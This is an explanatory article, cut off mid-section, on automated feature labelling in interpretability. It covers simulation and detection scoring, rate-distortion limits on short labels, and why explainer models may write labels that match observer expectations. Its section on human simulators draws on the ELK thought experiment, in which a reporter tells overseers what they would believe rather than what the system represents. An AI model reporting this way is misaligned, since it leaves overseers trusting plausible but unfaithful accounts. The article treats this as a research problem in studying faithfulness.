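# Feature labels in AI interpretability: telling lossy but faithful labels from labels that simulate human expectations

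## What feature labels are and why a good score leaves their source open

A feature label is a short description, in ordinary language, of what one internal signal of a neural network responds to or does. Examples are "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" and "plural nouns". Large language models contain far too many of these signals for people to label by hand, so since 2023 researchers have had other language models write the labels and usually grade them as well. Most of the labels are imperfect. Some leave things out because they are short. Others give what a person would guess from a glance at a few examples, whether or not the network works that way. The grades in common use do not distinguish between the two cases.

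### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the layer's activation at that token. The simplest signal to study is a neuron, a single unit in a layer that takes one value per token. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total.

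Neurons are hard to describe because most are "polysemantic", meaning that the same neuron fires in contexts that have little in common (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*). One explanation combines two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, so each concept corresponds to a weighted combination of neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network could hold more concepts than it has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from both hypotheses.

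The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that are left:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present in $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while penalising the use of many directions at once. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) enforce sparsity more directly by keeping the $k$ largest values and setting the rest to zero.

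A feature can be a neuron or a learned direction, as long as it takes a value on each piece of input. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. So even a perfect label for every feature could leave up to 35% of that variance undescribed.

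### How a language model writes and grades a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure behind most current labelling and applied it to every neuron in GPT-2 XL.

Bills and colleagues first ran a large body of text through the model and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the same pipeline, describes the sample as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data. For each neuron, Bills and colleagues picked the five excerpts with the highest activations on any single token. They gave these to GPT-4, with each token's activation listed beside it, and asked for a short description of the neuron's behaviour. The model that writes the description is called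 the explainer, and the description is the label.

Then comes the grading. A scorer, which in this case was GPT-4 again, receives the label and some text that the explainer has not seen. It does not receive the real activations. From the label alone it predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$, taken over all tokens:

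$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values, and a score near 0 means the label didn't help predict them. The score depends only on the pattern, so it would stay the same if the scorer doubled every prediction.

Many neurons fire so rarely that a random sample of text contains almost no activations to test a label against. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. In a stricter test, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's real values with the predicted ones inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's output changed. That test takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation,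 which they found to be a reasonable stand-in.

OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons with labels that scored 0.8 or more, but acknowledged that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. It also pointed out that the labels describe which text activates a neuron but not what the neuron does next, a limit that applies even to labels with high scores. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

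Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, labels each feature from forty 32-token excerpts, and they estimate the cost at about $200 per million features. They also use the label to make yes-or-no judgments. In "detection", the scorer judges whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. They reason that an SAE feature is inactive almost all the time, so most of what there is to know about it is when it fires.

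### One feature and three labels

While working on the 2023 project, Leo Gao found a neuron that fired at the end of "don't stop" and noticed that GPT-4's labels for it were too broad. The neuron responded to "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" earned a high score, and Gao and colleagues later used the case as a warning. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI retold it with "don't" and "won't". The three labels discussed next are for a hypothetical feature that fires only on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

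The label "the word *stop*" is too broad because it includes bus stops and stop signs, while "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop". "Encouragement to persist" describes a theme, which an explainer could easily arrive at if the five strongest excerpts happened to be song lyrics and pep talks.

Correlation only lightly penalizes the broad label. Suppose the feature fires only on the first "stop" in "Don't stop now, the bus stop is close". A scorer given the label "the word *stop*" wrongly predicts that it also fires on the second. If each word counts as one token, the correlation is still about 0.65. The penalty is smaller on a typical test set because few random excerpts contain the word at all. EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall, meaning that it rewards a label for covering the cases where the feature fires and does little to penalize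 it for covering others. Gao and colleagues expect this to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

Yes-or-no scoring has a related difficulty. A test might have 100 excerpts on which the feature fires, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and 100 on which it is silent. To make the test hard, 40 of the silent excerpts contain "stop" in some other phrase. Of the firing excerpts, 70 urge somebody on, as do 10 of the silent ones ("keep going, you're nearly there"). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firing excerpts that the scorer accepts and the share of silent excerpts that it rejects.

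| Label | Firing excerpts accepted | Silent excerpts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word *stop*" | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.80 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.80 |
| "encouragement to persist" | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.80 |

The numbers are invented, but nothing about them is strange. All three labels score 0.80, and they are not equally good. "The word *stop*" drops a condition and "*stop* after *don't*" drops a case. Both faults are omissions, and a reader who takes either label as a partial description has learned something true about the feature. "Encouragement to persist" is a false claim. The feature fires just as readily on "the bleeding won't stop", and encouragement has nothing to do with it. (Read strictly, as a rule for when the feature fires, "the word *stop*" is false as well, so the line between the two faults depends on how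 much a short label claims.)

Combining tests helps a little. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper on writing labels in a structured language, notes that different metrics penalize different errors. In one of its metrics, a model writes new text to fit the label and the researchers check whether the feature fires on it. This metric penalizes labels that are too broad, while detection penalizes labels that are too narrow more heavily. Together, the two metrics would therefore distinguish "the word *stop*" from "*stop* after *don't*". They would help less in identifying "encouragement to persist", because it loses points on both, as a merely vague label also would.

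A label can score highly and still omit what distinguishes its feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a set of features in which more than 100 carry the label "plural nouns". A score of 0.95 for one of them means that the label predicts when that feature fires, but it may predict the others equally well.

Part of a score may not come from the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for GPT-2 features stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. By Chen's reconstruction, excerpts had an average of 3.6 marked tokens when the feature did not fire and 1.9 when it did. A rule that only counted marks, without using the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had given the rule the number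 of marks in excerpts where the feature does not fire, but a version without this information still scored higher, at 0.902 to 0.844, on 500 features that Chen had held back. The original GPT-2 data show a similar pattern. On 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.160, while a rule based only on the order of the excerpts in the file reached 0.227, though Chen devised that rule after seeing the data.

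The labels still carry some information about their features. When text was cut at random points to remove the positional clue, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right label and at 0.013 when it had another feature's. Chen's finding concerns the level of a score, which people tend to look at when they decide whether to trust a label. Chen does not find that published rankings of features are wrong.

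The level of the score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, on all four metrics they tried. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, compared with less than 7% for the SAE's design. A middling score for "encouragement to persist", or for a better label, could therefore be the result of an unlucky draw.

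Finally, a scorer that shares the explainer's assumptions can give a wrong label a high score. This might happen when GPT-4 is both explainer and scorer and interprets "don't stop" as encouragement each time.

### Plausible labels and human simulators

The label "encouragement to persist" is attractive because it sounds right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave this problem its standard vocabulary before anyone was labelling features with language models. "Plausibility" is how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off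 than with no explanation.

They argue that people should not grade faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and human judges end up measuring plausibility instead. They also hold that every explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, so they want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. On that view, an incomplete label can still be faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to newer systems that describe a whole activation rather than a single feature. It gives the example of a description in which the model decides to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful.

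*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to examine why a system would produce plausible descriptions instead of faithful ones. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor's internal computation must account for the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, even though the picture looks fine. The designers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

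Two different reporters would do perfectly in that training. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The person is always right on the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not favor the direct translator. They give different answers when the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

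An explainer is in a similar position to the reporter. The excerpts are its video, and the feature's real function is what an observer cannot see directly. The comparison is loose in one respect, because Bills and colleagues did not train GPT-4 to report on GPT-2 and showed it only text and activation values. Still, those values come from inside the network. If the feature activates on "stop" in "the bleeding won't stop" but on nothing in "keep going", the explainer has good reason to drop the theme of encouragement. A label is lossy but faithful if it depends on the feature's real function in this way and omits detail without asserting anything false. It is expectation-matching if it depends only on what an observer would expect from the visible clues, whatever the feature does.

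Labels that match human expectations are often correct, because many features do what they appear to do. For those features, a good guess and a faithful report use the same words, just as the two reporters give the same answers to every easy question about the diamond. A high or middling score is therefore compatible with either source. Which observations would distinguish a label that has lost some detail from one that only repeats what an observer would expect?

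## How a short label can leave things out and still be true

Any label short enough to be useful leaves something out. Before attributing an error to what an explainer expected, a researcher needs to know which errors would occur just because the label is short. The relevant theory is lossy compression, which describes how much of a signal a receiver can recover when the sender can send only a limited number of bits.

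### Labels as codes

Think of labelling as sending a message. A feature $F$ has some pattern of behaviour, the explainer turns it into a label $L$, and a reader (a person or a scorer) uses the label to form a prediction $\hat{F}$ of that behaviour. The rate of the labels is the information they carry about the features:

$$I(F;L) = H(F) - H(F \mid L)$$

Here $H(F)$ is the reader's uncertainty, in bits, before seeing the label, and $H(F \mid L)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Each bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates. A stock phrase that appears in every label adds to the word count but not to the rate. Distortion is the reader's average error, for example the squared difference between real and predicted activations.

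Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how the two limit each other. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, start from his rate-distortion function, which in the notation used here is

$$R(D_0) = \inf_{p(\hat{F} \mid F)\,:\; \mathbb{E}[d(F,\hat{F})] \le D_0} I(F;\hat{F})$$

This is the lowest rate that keeps the average error $d$ within a budget $D_0$. A tighter budget never lowers the rate.

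The information in real labels can be measured. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* uses a collection of 722 features from two small models, to which human experts gave only 235 different labels, averaging about three words each. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, and the labels provide 6.65. Even if every label is true, a reader is typically left with the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates. The experts seem to have known that their labels left things out. Of the 70 features with an additional note, 39 have a note containing a hedge such as "mostly" or "except".

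The rate of 6.65 bits measures how well the labels tell features apart, not whether they are right. If someone shuffled the 235 labels so that "plural nouns" always stood for "she", the rate would stay the same, but the distortion would rise because a reader who took the labels literally would make far worse predictions.

### Conditions for faithful loss

A lossy label counts as faithful here if it meets three conditions:

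1. The label changes when the feature's function changes enough to make the old label wrong.
2. The label asserts nothing false on a stated range of inputs.
3. The reader's error falls as the explainer gets room for a longer label.

The label is required to change with the function, but a short label can't follow every change because many different features must share it. If the hypothetical "stop" feature began to respond to "can't stop" as well as "don't stop" and "won't stop", the label "the word *stop*" could stay the same, but it would have to change if the feature switched to "go". Because the requirement concerns what would happen to the label if the function were different, looking at one label can't show whether it is met.

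Whether a label is true depends on how the reader takes it. "The word *stop*" is false as a complete rule but true as a necessary condition, because the feature fires only on that word. "*Stop* after *don't*" is true as a sufficient condition, because the feature always fires in that context. "Encouragement to persist" is false as either kind of condition, though it might happen to be accurate within a narrower range of inputs, such as song lyrics.

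The range also matters because faithfulness is relative to a chosen set of data, as Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) define it in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Checking an explanation on naturally occurring text can show that it fits what the network normally does. To show that it fits the causes of that behavior, a researcher must also check it on cases where someone has intervened on the network. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues also point out that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial. Such a label can never be false, but it fails the other two conditions because it stays the same whatever the component does.

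A missing detail counts as an omission only if a longer label improves on the shorter one. If the explainer had the detail but ran out of room, more room should let it include some of what was missing. For example, "*stop* after *don't*" becomes "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", and the reader no longer misses *won't stop*. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) built labels that grow in this way, using weighted lists of concepts to describe neurons in image classifiers. The average correlation between predicted and real activations rose from 0.355 with four concepts to 0.377 with five.

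### Colour words

Colour words in human languages are a well-studied example of labels that leave out a great deal and are still accurate. People can distinguish far more colours than they have common words for. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) asked whether languages use their few colour words well.

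In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind, represented as a small cloud of probability around a point in a standard map of human colour perception. The cloud allows for the fact that perception is imprecise. The speaker picks a word, and an ideal listener reconstructs the average of all the colours that the word might have meant, weighted by how likely each one is. If $M$ is the speaker's meaning, $W$ the word and $Y$ the actual colour, an efficient language minimizes

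$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;Y)$$

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, or rate. The second is its accuracy, which increases as the gap between what the speaker meant and what the listener reconstructs shrinks. The number $\beta$ sets how much weight accuracy gets. When $\beta$ is low, the best vocabulary has one word covering all colours, and as $\beta$ grows, it divides them into more categories.

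Zaslavsky and colleagues compared this ideal with American English and with survey data from 110 languages of non-industrialized societies, whose speakers had named 330 colour chips. On languages held out from the fitting, the average shortfall from the optimum was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for a rival account that measures complexity by counting colour terms. The researchers chose a value of $\beta$ for each language, so the result shows that each language lies close to its own point on the curve of best trade-offs.

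Colour words also meet the conditions for faithful loss. "Blue" is true of a navy jacket, the speaker would use another word if the jacket were red, and "navy blue" reduces the listener's error. This kind of efficiency doesn't seem to need a human speaker. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game and found that they reached a balance of accuracy and complexity similar to that of human languages. The result depended on the networks having to communicate in discrete symbols.

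But the networks in that game succeeded or failed together, depending on whether the message got through. An explainer that writes feature labels from a prompt has no partner that shares its success or failure, so the colour results show that short names can be accurate, but not that explainers produce such names.

### Why good compression leans towards the typical

A listener who hears a navy jacket described as "blue" and pictures an average blue gets the shade wrong. Any efficient lossy code leads to errors like this, towards the typical case, which makes it harder to identify labels that merely match expectations.

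Suppose a label has to convey a single number $t$ about a feature, and that across features this number follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With $R$ bits, the lowest achievable average squared error is $D = \sigma^2 2^{-2R}$. The best reconstruction $\hat{t}$ satisfies

$$t = \hat{t} + n$$

where the leftover $n$ has variance $D$ and is independent of $\hat{t}$. It follows that $\hat{t}$ has variance $\sigma^2 - D$, and its covariance with $t$ is the same. Dividing that covariance by $\sigma^2$ gives the average reconstruction for a feature whose true value is $t$:

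$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{t} \mid t] = m + (1 - 2^{-2R})(t - m)$$

At half a bit, the reader recovers 50% of the feature's deviation from the mean. One bit recovers 75%, and two bits recover 94%.

For example, suppose the strongest excerpts for a group of features all look like pep talks. Let $t$ be the percentage of a feature's activations that fall on text urging someone on, and let the group's average be 60%. One feature has a true value of 28% and another has 92%. (These numbers are invented, and a percentage is only roughly Gaussian.)

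| Rate in bits | Deviation recovered | Average report when the truth is 28% | Average report when the truth is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 76% |
| 1 | 75% | 36% | 84% |
| 2 | 94% | 30% | 90% |

At half a bit, the first feature seems much more concerned with encouragement than it is. No code can do better at that rate, though a critic could easily think the explainer had projected a theme onto the data. An error in the expected direction is therefore not enough to prove that an explainer is matching expectations.

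The way researchers choose test cases can make the pull towards the mean look worse. With an ideal explainer, the true values of all the features that receive the same report average out to exactly that report, but features that share an unusual true value still receive reports that are, on average, closer to the mean. Anyone who collects surprising features and then checks their labels will therefore find that the labels make those features seem more ordinary than they are.

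Faithful compression still differs from guessing in how the error responds to a higher rate. With faithful compression, each extra bit shrinks the pull by a factor of four. An explainer that relies only on visible clues, whatever the feature does, can't keep improving this way. If the clues contain $R_c$ bits about $t$, no label based on them alone can bring the average squared error below $\sigma^2 2^{-2R_c}$. With clues worth half a bit, at least half the variance remains whether the label is a sentence or a page long. Adding words about coaches, choruses and finishing lines won't bring the report any closer to 28%.

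Errors should also cancel across the whole group. At half a bit, the report is 16 points too high for the first feature and 16 too low for the second. This depends on the reader's assumptions fitting the group. Suppose the label passes on a noisy measurement of $t$, and the reader interprets it using an assumed mean $m'$ in place of the real $m$. The average error is then

$$2^{-2R}(m' - m)$$

A reader who assumes an average of 80% when the real one is 60% will overestimate by an average of 5 points at one bit and 1.25 points at two. A consistent bias across many features would therefore suggest that someone's assumptions are wrong. Finding no bias proves much less, because a guesser with accurate expectations would also be right on average.

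At any single label length, a faithful label and one guessed from clues can have errors that look the same. An explainer that guesses from clues worth one bit recovers 75% of the deviation, as does a faithful label with a rate of one bit. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to test longer labels or change the feature's function without changing the clues. If the longer labels were no more accurate, that wouldn't show that the explainer was guessing, since an explainer with full access to the feature might be bad at using the extra room. The calculation also sets a limit for an ideal code, and the value of $R$ for the property that a researcher cares about isn't known for any English label.

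### True labels that mislead

A label can be true and still mislead readers who assume it is complete. Oikarinen and Weng found that neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, activates most strongly on images of snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. The label "snow" is true of the images that activate the neuron most, but it leaves out the dog-like animals.

A neuron's strongest activations also account for little of what it does. When Oikarinen and Weng switched off a network's neurons one at a time and measured the change in its predictions, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect. The top half of images accounted for about 77%. Many labelling methods look only at the strongest examples, so their labels can be accurate about the inputs they cover yet leave out most of the neuron's influence.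 Adding the four words "at its strongest activations" would keep such a label from misleading readers.

A small average error doesn't rule this out either. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) studies methods that explain single predictions by approximating the model with a simple formula near one input. Such an explanation can be accurate on average near that input but wrong on the inputs it singles out, which are the ones a user will apply it to. The paper proposes a constraint that ties the explanation to those inputs. With this constraint, a small average error was in practice a reliable sign that the explanation was accurate on them too. Feature labels usually have no such constraint. A scorer that tests "snow" mostly on indoor photographs would find few mistakes, even though the label would often fail to predict how the neuron responds to huskies.

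Readers can also mistake a label for a unique name. In the collection above, the label "plural nouns" applies to 101 features across 18 layers, so a researcher who reports that "the plural nouns feature" drives some behaviour has described the feature accurately but hasn't identified which one it is.

### What description length adds

Several accounts of interpretability combine rate and distortion into one quantity. They build on the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that allows someone to transmit the data in the fewest bits. Gauderis and colleagues apply it to a network's behaviour:

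$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The first term is the length of the explanation, and the second is the cost of correcting its mistakes.

This way of counting distinguishes the three labels for the "stop" feature, which all had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on the invented test of 100 firing and 100 silent excerpts. Without a label, stating which of the 200 excerpts make the feature fire takes 200 bits. "The word *stop*" rules out 60 excerpts for certain, which leaves 140 to sort out, of which 100 fire. If the reader knows those proportions, that takes about 121 bits. "*Stop* after *don't*" identifies 60 excerpts that certainly fire and also leaves about 121 bits. In this example, each of these labels only leaves something out, so the reader can still rely on one side of its predictions. "Encouragement to persist" makes a false claim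 and is wrong in both directions, so the reader can't be certain about any excerpt and needs about 141 bits. The method also shows when a longer label is worthwhile. Adding "or *won't*" to the narrow label removes all 121 bits of correction, so it is worth doing if the extra words take fewer bits than that.

A merely vague label would leave a large correction too, however, so the bit count doesn't reveal where a bad label came from.

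Most of the published work applies the principle to the decomposition of a network into features, one step before labelling. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a lossy code for activations. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$ available, and each value needs $B$ bits, a token costs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, the code is 1,405 bits long. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, although the comparison favors the SAE because it recovers only 93% of the variance. A dictionary at the other extreme has a separate entry for every possible text, so only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than the 1,405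 bits for the moderately sparse code, because identifying one entry in such a large dictionary takes many bits. On images of handwritten digits, the features in the shortest code resembled pen strokes. Those in sparser codes were nearly memorized whole digits, and those in denser codes were fragments of digits.

Short codes don't always have parts that are easy to label. In a toy case with four concepts and only three features, Mencattini and colleagues found that an SAE's features nearly matched single concepts at first, then rotated into mixtures because mixing reduced the error. They prove that requiring one concept per feature can never improve the best achievable rate or error, and show that how much it worsens them depends on how often concepts occur together. If "don't stop" and cheering usually arrive in the same text, an efficient SAE may well merge them, and a label that mentions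 only one leaves out half of what the feature represents.

The choice of what to encode also matters. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts the bits needed to send an activation at a fixed level of error, and finds that groups of two to four directions give the shortest description in the image models it studies. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a network's parameters instead. One setting controls how finely its method divides the network, and when that setting is zero, the method returns the whole network as a single part. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) treats short descriptions of activations, of parameters and of computations as different goals, and regards finding a principled measure of simplicity as an open problem.

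How simple an English label is depends on the reader's goals, prior beliefs and abilities, as Gauderis and colleagues note of explanations in general. In an ideal code, a message with probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits, so a label that the reader finds four times as probable as another is two bits shorter. Pressure for brevity therefore favours labels that the reader already half expects, whether or not they fit the feature. Gauderis and colleagues guard against this by first setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the simplest explanation that meets it. An explainer told to answer in a few words is under the same pressure but has no such minimum.

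## How an explainer comes to write what an observer would expect

An explainer matches expectations when its labels depend on the feature only through clues that an outside observer could also see. If $L$ is the label, $F$ the feature's function and $C$ the clues, the condition is

$$I(L;F \mid C) = 0$$

A reader who already has the clues learns nothing more about the feature from the label. Such a label can still be informative, because the clues depend on the feature, but it can't contain more information about the feature than the clues do ($I(L;F) \le I(C;F)$).

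### Two features with the same top excerpts

The hypothetical "stop" feature is a negation feature, since it fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A second hypothetical feature, the encouragement feature, fires on the last word of any phrase that urges someone on. Both features have the same five strongest excerpts, which are song lyrics and pep talks where the activation peaks on "stop". They differ only on weaker excerpts. Only the negation feature fires on "the bleeding won't stop", and only the encouragement feature fires on "keep going".

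If the two features are equally common, someone who has seen the five excerpts is one bit short of knowing which feature produced them. Explainers could supply different amounts of that bit:

| How the explainer chooses between the two labels | $I(L;F \mid C)$ in bits |
|---|---|
| Always writes "encouragement to persist" | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 |
| Checks weaker excerpts and is right 80% of the time | 0.28 |
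| Checks weaker excerpts and is always right | 1 |

The explainer that always writes "encouragement to persist" supplies none of this quantity, even though its label is right for one of the two features. The quantity is an average over many features, so nobody can compute it from a single label.

The definition also depends on what counts as a clue. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the excerpts together with the activation values. If $C$ includes everything in that prompt, the condition holds for every label GPT-4 writes, because the model has no other information about the particular neuron. The definition needs a narrower set of clues to be useful, such as the text of the excerpts without the values. The condition then tests whether the values made any difference to the label.

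The reverse case occurs in a real network, where one neuron has different top excerpts in different collections of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in an early Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they began with dates, and in novels they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Anyone who had seen only one collection would have written a confident label that described the collection as much as the neuron.

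### Whose expectations

An expected label might reflect the explainer's own assumptions, its prediction of what people would say, or what people actually say, and these often differ.

An explainer's own assumptions can be quite foreign to people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a made-up word so that Gemma, a small Google model, would answer in a single sentence whenever a prompt contained it. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the answers of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a person grading the synonym for plausibility would have rejected it.

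The human simulator uses a model of what people would say. An explainer could learn such a model from people's ratings of labels and still mispredict what they would say.

People's answers also differ. In the BERT study, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been selected by the neuron's activation or at random. Both saw a pattern in only 4 of the 29 random sets, but at least one did in 15. Some annotators found patterns far more readily than others.

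The equation above covers all three, since each can produce a label from the clues alone. In testing, a label that differs from what people would guess may therefore be faithful, or it may be the explainer's own guess.

### How expectation enters a label

One way an explainer can come to write what an observer would expect is by seeing only the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly. Suppose it initially thinks the feature is nine times as likely to detect encouragement as negation. The five strongest excerpts fit both hypotheses equally well, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and its best guess is "encouragement to persist". If it then sees that the feature also fires, more weakly, on "the bleeding won't stop", and this is 50 times as probable under negation as under encouragement, the odds become 50 to 9 in favour of negation, a probability of about 85%. Leaving out weaker activations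 therefore removes the excerpts most likely to overturn the explainer's first guess.

An explainer can write the label an observer would expect without intending to deceive. If it reports its best guess from the evidence it has seen, it will write the expected label whenever that evidence doesn't favour another.

Strong activations can also suggest a theme that has little to do with the feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their exercise with random directions in BERT's activation space. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 27 of 33 random directions, about the same share as for neurons (20 of 25). The researchers explain that BERT places sentences on similar topics close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a topic. The percentages may not carry over to SAE features, because the samples were small and the activations summarized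 whole sentences, but the general warning still applies. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that methods recover a network's real directions only under certain assumptions, and that a recognizable label is no evidence that those assumptions hold.

An explainer can also write what an observer would expect because it prefers concepts that have names. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 labelled it "third-person singular present-tense verbs" ending in "-s". A sentence written to fit that label, about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, didn't activate the feature at all, while one listing invented film titles with "Hates" in them activated it strongly. English has a grammatical term for verbs like "hates" but none for film titles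 that contain the word. He and colleagues call GPT-5's label spurious, but "hates" is such a verb, so the fault is partly that the label leaves out the film titles. They chose the example to show off a competing method and tested each label with only one sentence, so it illustrates the preference but doesn't establish it.

The explainer's instructions can have the same effect, because most methods ask for one short description per feature. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) instead takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity and labels each group. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning responded to quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles, among other things. An explainer that must name one concept for this neuron can pick one of these and omit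 the rest, or look for a theme that unites them. Looking for a theme is likely to produce a false claim, because there may not be one.

When an explainer writes five labels for a neuron, one of them may fit by luck. PRISM measured how often text written to fit a label activated the neuron more than ordinary text did, where 0.5 is chance. The best of a neuron's five labels averaged 0.85. With labels from other neurons, the best of five still reached 0.65.

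Training can teach an explainer to write what an observer would expect. He et al. trained explainers that receive a feature's direction as input and see no excerpts. The explainers first learned to imitate labels from Neuronpedia, most of which a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, had written after reading excerpts. A perfect imitator would write whatever GPT-4o-mini would have written, including its mistakes. Readers would learn no more from its labels than from the excerpts, even though it had full access to the direction.

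The explainer trained only by imitation scored lowest of the versions compared. It then wrote several labels per feature, another model wrote text to fit each label, and the explainer was rewarded for the labels whose text activated the feature most. One round of this raised its score for capturing the inputs that activate a feature by 20 percentage points. Imitation had therefore left out information that the explainer could learn to use. Systems that describe whole activations often similarly start by learning from another model's guesses about what a network is "thinking".

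### A correct theme with guessed details

An explainer can also read part of a feature correctly and guess the rest. If a label consists of a theme $T$ and details $D$, the information it adds to the clues splits into two terms:

$$I(T,D;F \mid C) = I(T;F \mid C) + I(D;F \mid C,T)$$

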